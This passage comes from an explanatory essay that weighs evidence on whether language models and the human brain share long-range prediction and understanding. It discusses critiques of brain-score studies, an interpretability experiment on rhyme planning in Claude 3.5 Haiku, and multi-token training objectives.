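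This answer is good for predictions of specific words but weaker for vague expectations, which the embeddings of the words that actually followed may describe poorly. A null result also depends on how sensitive the test is, and another reviewer noted that the paper largely lacked significance tests and measures of variability.

The same reviewer pointed out that Azizpour and colleagues gave GPT-2 only 50 tokens of context, whereas Caucheteux and colleagues gave it up to 1,024. The difference could matter for long-range prediction. In Goldstein's experiment, the match between GPT-2's predictions and people's guesses kept improving until the model had about 100 words of context. Azizpour and colleagues promised to repeat the analysis with longer contexts and to add significance tests.

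Both critical papers reject pre-onset encoding as proof of prediction, but they disagree about its cause. Azizpour and colleagues removed the influence of the eight previous words from each embedding, found that pre-onset encoding hardly changed, and concluded that correlations between neighbouring embeddings couldn't account for it. Schönmann and colleagues showed that this kind of correction leaves the effect intact even in the sound of the speech itself. Their argument is stronger, and Azizpour and colleagues acknowledge in their reply to reviewers that leftover dependencies might explain the remaining effect.

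### New evidence of anticipation

Goldstein's and King's groups don't appear to have answered these criticisms in print. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, from November 2025, still lists predicting the next word before it begins among the principles for which researchers have found neural evidence. Other groups have reported new signs of anticipation.

*The predictive brain* (Kölbl, Tziridis and colleagues, 2026) reports MEG and electroencephalography (EEG, which measures voltages on the scalp) recordings from 29 people listening to an audiobook. Nouns that were more predictable according to language models evoked a smaller response and were preceded by more brain activity. Neuroscience News presented this as confirmation that the brain predicts. The smaller response is a familiar finding. The earlier activity is more relevant here, but the words before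 predictable nouns differ systematically from those before surprising ones, so the activity may be a response to those words rather than a sign of prediction. Schönmann's benchmark would be a useful check on this result too.

Desbordes, Piron and colleagues (2026) presented *Are predictable words processed earlier?* at a conference in September. They studied the same three people listening to Sherlock Holmes, but took activations from LLaMA models that had received only the text before the current word. These activations matched brain activity in two periods, one around the start of the word and another about half a second later. In both periods, deeper layers matched later activity. This ordering was clearer in the early period for predictable words and in the late period for unpredictable words.

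That could mean that the brain starts processing a predictable word before hearing it, a possibility that Desbordes and colleagues raise. But activations computed from the preceding text also contain information about that text, so the early match might partly reflect the brain's response to words the listener had just heard. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) also examined whether the order of a model's layers matches the timing of brain activity. It divided words into four groups by predictability and found that predictability alone couldn't explain the match.

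## What the findings imply about planning and understanding in language models

The 2023 paper also claims that language models lack the long-range, multi-level prediction that the brain supposedly performs. This could mean that developers train the models to predict only the next word, that the models' activations contain no information about later words, or that the models can't write long, coherent text.

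Caucheteux and colleagues come close to making all three claims. They write that language models are "mostly trained to make adjacent and word-level predictions". They treat a forecast score that peaks beyond the next word as a sign that the model "lacks brain-like forecast". They also open by listing tasks that models did badly at the time, such as writing long stories, and suggest that predictive coding might explain why.

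Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a model trained only to predict the next word could still learn to look ahead, because looking ahead may help it predict that word.

### What the GPT-2 evidence covers

The claim about training was true of GPT-2 and could be established without brain recordings. The recordings showed that a longer-range training objective slightly raised GPT-2's brain scores.

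The evidence about activations is weaker. No model can predict everything a narrator will say, so adding the real upcoming words could improve the fit to brain activity even for a model that looks ahead. The control with GPT-2's own continuations is fairer. But GPT-2 computes those continuations from the same story, so its activations for the words so far already contain the information needed to generate them, even if extracting it takes more processing. The forecast score shows only that a weighted sum of one layer's activations for the current word doesn't capture some of this information.

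Caucheteux and colleagues also compressed the activations to 20 numbers before fitting the regression. Any information about later words lost in this step doesn't explain the result, because the forecast effect was slightly larger without the compression.

### Planning a rhyme

A more direct way to test whether activations contain information about later words is to change them and see what the model writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They broke its activations down into features, patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic. Then they traced how the features affect one another and the output.

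In one experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had started the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line ending in "green", which made sense but no longer rhymed.

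When the researchers changed the supposed plan, the outcome changed too, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. "Rabbit" was the seventh word of its line, so the model represented a word about as far ahead as the eight words at which the forecast score peaked. At least in this model, then, the activations do contain information about later words.

However, a rhyme is an unusually good reason to plan, because it leaves only a few possible endings. The model was also choosing its own words, whereas a listener has to guess someone else's. So the experiment doesn't show that Claude forecasts over several timescales at once, as the 2023 paper says the brain does, or whether the much smaller GPT-2 plans at all.

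In a discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who seems to have worked on the research gives a simple example of why training a model to predict the next word would lead to planning. Someone who studies the stars is "an astronomer". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to have some information about the word after it.

Angius, Perconti and colleagues (2025) make the same point more generally in *Making sense of transformer success*. When engineers train a vision system to tell cyclists from pedestrians, it learns from errors at the task they want it to do. Errors in next-word prediction reveal much less about what a language model has learned. Angius and colleagues borrow the philosopher David Chalmers's analogy with evolution, which selects only for fitness but produced animals that can see and fly.

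### Training on more than the next word

Some developers have since changed the training objective. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once, typically four, using a shared body and a separate output for each position. At 13 billion parameters, such a model solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than a comparable next-token model, but small models didn't benefit.

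The Chinese company DeepSeek used a version of multi-token prediction to train DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, which learned to predict one extra token. GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-Next, two open models from 2025, also use the method. Much of its appeal is speed, since a model can draft several tokens and then check them together.

Multi-token prediction extends the prediction range by a few tokens but still scores the model on exact tokens, so it remains some way from what Caucheteux and colleagues proposed. They retrained GPT-2 to predict later activations rather than later words. They reason that the exact words of a story soon become unpredictable, while its meaning may stay predictable for much longer.

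Many developers also train their models with reinforcement learning, which can score a whole answer at once. GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, but for many current models this is just the first stage of training.

### Failures that models have overcome

The failures listed in the 2023 paper are out of date. Caucheteux and colleagues cited models that got stuck in repetitive loops, struggled to summarise text or hold a coherent dialogue, and matched verbs with the wrong subjects in sentences like "the keys that the man holds are here". Today's models routinely summarise long documents and carry on long conversations. According to the February 2026 review *Linguistics and Human Brain*, language models approach or surpass human benchmarks at resolving ambiguity and at working out what words like "she" or "it" refer to (anaphora).

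This progress also casts some doubt on the explanation. If models had failed because their training lacked long-range, multi-level prediction, they should have kept failing until someone added it. Judging by the methods they have made public, developers mostly used bigger models, more data and further training rather than the objective the 2023 paper recommends. But they changed many things at once, and some of those changes may have encouraged planning, so the evidence is only suggestive.

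### Whose comprehension?

*Deep language algorithms predict semantic comprehension from brain activity* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2022) seems to connect brain scores directly with understanding. The study used fMRI recordings of 101 people who listened to some of seven short stories and answered questions about each one afterwards. The researchers computed a brain score from GPT-2's eighth layer for each of 237 pairs of a listener and a story. These brain scores had a correlation of 0.50 with the listeners' scores on the questions.

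This result is about how well the listeners understood the stories. Everyone who heard a given story heard the same words, so GPT-2's activations were the same for all of them, and any difference in their brain scores has to come from the people or their recordings. The correlation between brain scores and comprehension held within every story, always above 0.40 and as high as 0.76, but it can't measure how well GPT-2 understood anything.

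The correlation between GPT-2's brain scores and comprehension indicates that the information GPT-2 shares with the brain is related to following a story. Basic features of the sound, such as the rate of words and the identity of speech sounds, gave a correlation with comprehension of only 0.17. GPT-2's static word embeddings did better, but their correlation was still 0.12 lower than the eighth layer's, so context added something. The link with comprehension was also strong in areas like the angular gyrus, where brain scores were modest, and weaker in auditory areas, where brain scores were higher.

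Attention could explain a good part of the link between brain scores and comprehension. When a listener's mind wanders, the story has less influence on their brain activity, which lowers the brain score, and they also miss details needed to answer the questions. Sleepiness or restlessness might produce the same pattern. Caucheteux and colleagues concluded from supplementary analyses that attention may explain some, but not all, of the brain scores. They acknowledge that they didn't control for attention, prior knowledge or working memory, and call for experiments that manipulate these factors.

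They also understate how much of the variability in comprehension remains unexplained. They put it at half, but a correlation of 0.50 accounts for 25% of the variance and leaves 75%. The *p*-value, below 10⁻¹⁵, is probably too small, because the test treated the 237 combinations as independent although many came from the same people.

GPT-2 also seems to differ from the brain in how its early layers use context. Limiting the first layer to the last ten words raised its correlation with comprehension by 0.06, whereas the middle layers did better with a long context. Caucheteux and colleagues suggest that transformers might become more brain-like if their early layers could only use nearby words.

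### From resemblance to understanding

None of the three papers by Caucheteux discussed here argues that the model understands language because it resembles the brain and the brain understands language. The comprehension study concludes only that GPT-2 retrieves information that "relates to human comprehension".

The argument needs a strong kind of resemblance to begin with, and brain scores directly measure only shared information. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine how researchers get from one to the other. They think a rule like this is often at work, even if few would defend it when stated openly:

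- If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do.

Guest and Martin say the rule is backwards. If a model does what humans do, we should expect it to correlate with human data. But inferring from the correlation that the model does what humans do affirms the consequent, like concluding from wet streets that it has rained. They give the example of two clocks whose faces are identical even though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip.

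They add that researchers apply the rule selectively. When an image classifier labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon because of changes no human would notice, researchers usually conclude that the model needs adjusting and rarely treat the failure as a reason to reject it.

A natural reply is that scientists aren't doing deductive logic. A correlation can make a hypothesis more probable without proving it. That's right, but how much more probable depends on how likely the correlation would be if the hypothesis were false. If *H* is the hypothesis that the model does what the brain does, and *C* is the observed correlation, then Bayes' rule gives

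P(H | C) / P(¬H | C) = [P(C | H) / P(C | ¬H)] × [P(H) / P(¬H)]

A correlation between a model and the brain is strong evidence that they process language in the same way only if it would be much less likely otherwise. A brain score above chance probably doesn't meet this condition, because even untrained networks get one. Rises in brain score during training are better evidence that models learn something relevant, but a model could learn the same facts about language as a person and use them differently. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) similarly concludes that researchers don't yet have a criterion for telling a real match in mechanism from a superficial correlation.

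The brain does understand, but whether a model's resemblance to it suggests understanding depends on which part of the brain the model resembles. Neuroscientists distinguish a language network, made up of mostly left-sided frontal and temporal areas that respond selectively to language. People with damage confined to these areas can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic, reason, and work out what others are thinking.

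*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) similarly distinguishes formal competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language in the world. *From Language to Cognition* tested which of the two is more closely related to how well a model fits brain activity. The researchers gave the Pythia models two grammar benchmarks and six others, on topics such as school science, everyday physics and social situations. Grammar scores tracked the fit to the brain's language network significantly more closely than the other scores did. Both grammar scores and fit levelled off early in training, while world knowledge and reasoning kept improving. Consistent with this, untrained models scored above chance on grammar and at chance on everything else.

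So a high brain score in the language network may mostly reflect grammar and related knowledge. A model could also become much better at reasoning without its score changing, so a score that has stopped rising is weak evidence about reasoning. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* notes that "the language network is not the whole mind". This objection applies less directly to Caucheteux's own studies, which covered the whole cortex. *From Language to Cognition* leaves open whether models come to resemble other networks as they learn to reason.

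Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the shared property is the one that understanding depends on. Static embeddings, for example, are only a lookup table, and hardly anyone would say they understand language, yet they predict brain activity fairly well. In the 2022 study of Dutch readers, Caucheteux and King got a score of 0.052 from static embeddings in the left superior temporal gyrus, higher than the whole-cortex average for a trained middle layer.

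### Better evidence for a connection

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* provides some of the best evidence that a model's brain fit matters for its language ability. The researchers trained three small models (BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters) to lose this fit, using fMRI recordings of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio show. They added an output to each model that predicted brain activity, then adjusted the rest of the model to make this prediction fail, while continuing to train it to predict words. The control models went through the same procedure with the brain scans in shuffled order, which left their brain fit largely intact.

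Across more than 200 language tasks, the controls' advantage was significant for BERT and Llama but not for GPT-2, where it narrowly missed significance on one dataset and was inconsistent on the other. Average differences within particular areas, such as syntax or reasoning, weren't significant either. Models trained to *increase* their brain fit beat the controls in every setting, though the original models, before any of this training, were still better in some.

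Language models get worse when the information that predicts brain responses is removed from them. This supports the idea that what they share with the brain is useful to them and not a by-product of the regression. But the brain responds to grammar and meaning, so removing whatever predicts its responses will tend to remove information about both. We would expect this to make the models worse whether or not they use that information the way a person does.

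Ariel Goldstein goes further than Caucheteux in describing the similarity. He was commenting on the finding that deeper layers of GPT-2 and Llama 2 match later brain activity, especially in Broca's area. In the AlphaGalileo press release *How Your Brain Understands Language May Be More Like AI*, he says that brains and models seem to converge on a similar "step-by-step buildup toward understanding".

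A match in the order of processing is stronger evidence of shared computation than a single brain score. But many systems that go from words to context would show roughly this order, and the recordings can't establish that the model's last steps amount to understanding.

### Understanding without a brain-like forecast

A difference between language models and the brain wouldn't show that the models don't understand, either. Suppose the forecast results hold up, and language models don't predict the way the brain does. By Guest and Martin's reasoning, this would be good evidence that the models don't do what humans do. But they might still understand in another way, just as a digital clock tells the time without cogs.

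Models can perform well in unusual ways. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that language models do equally well on scientific text whether it runs forwards or backwards, which people do not. This is a reason not to assume that a capable model processes language as we do, but it doesn't show what the model has learned about the subject.

Studies of the models themselves provide more useful evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features for an idea in different languages, and that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice that in a smaller model. This suggests that the model represents some meanings separately from any particular words. Whether that counts as understanding depends partly on what one means by the term, and comparing models with brains won't settle that either.

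### What the researchers and Meta said

Caucheteux and King list recurrent wiring, experience of the world, and the amount of text needed for learning among the differences between transformers and the brain. Since then, the difference in experience has narrowed and the difference in text has grown. Many current models learn from images as well as text, which the comprehension study mentioned when it said that GPT-2's limits "may be temporary". Meanwhile, training data grew from 40 gigabytes of text for GPT-2 to 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, according to Angius and colleagues. Models don't seem to need that much text to resemble the brain, though. *From Language to Cognition* cites work by Hosseini and colleagues in which models trained on about as much language as a child might encounter predicted brain responses well.

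Caucheteux and King wrote that finding the remaining differences is "by far, the major challenge" for building algorithms that learn and think like humans. In its discussion, the 2023 paper presents the advantage of brain-like prediction as speculation.

Meta's public summary from April 2022, *Building AI That Processes Language as People Do*, is less careful. It describes long-range prediction as "an ability that still challenges today's language models" and says that models are limited in anticipating "complex ideas, plots and narratives, like people do". The brain recordings don't test this, since they don't measure how well GPT-2 anticipates a plot. The summary also gives the number of volunteers as 345, the size of the full dataset, while the published analysis used 304.
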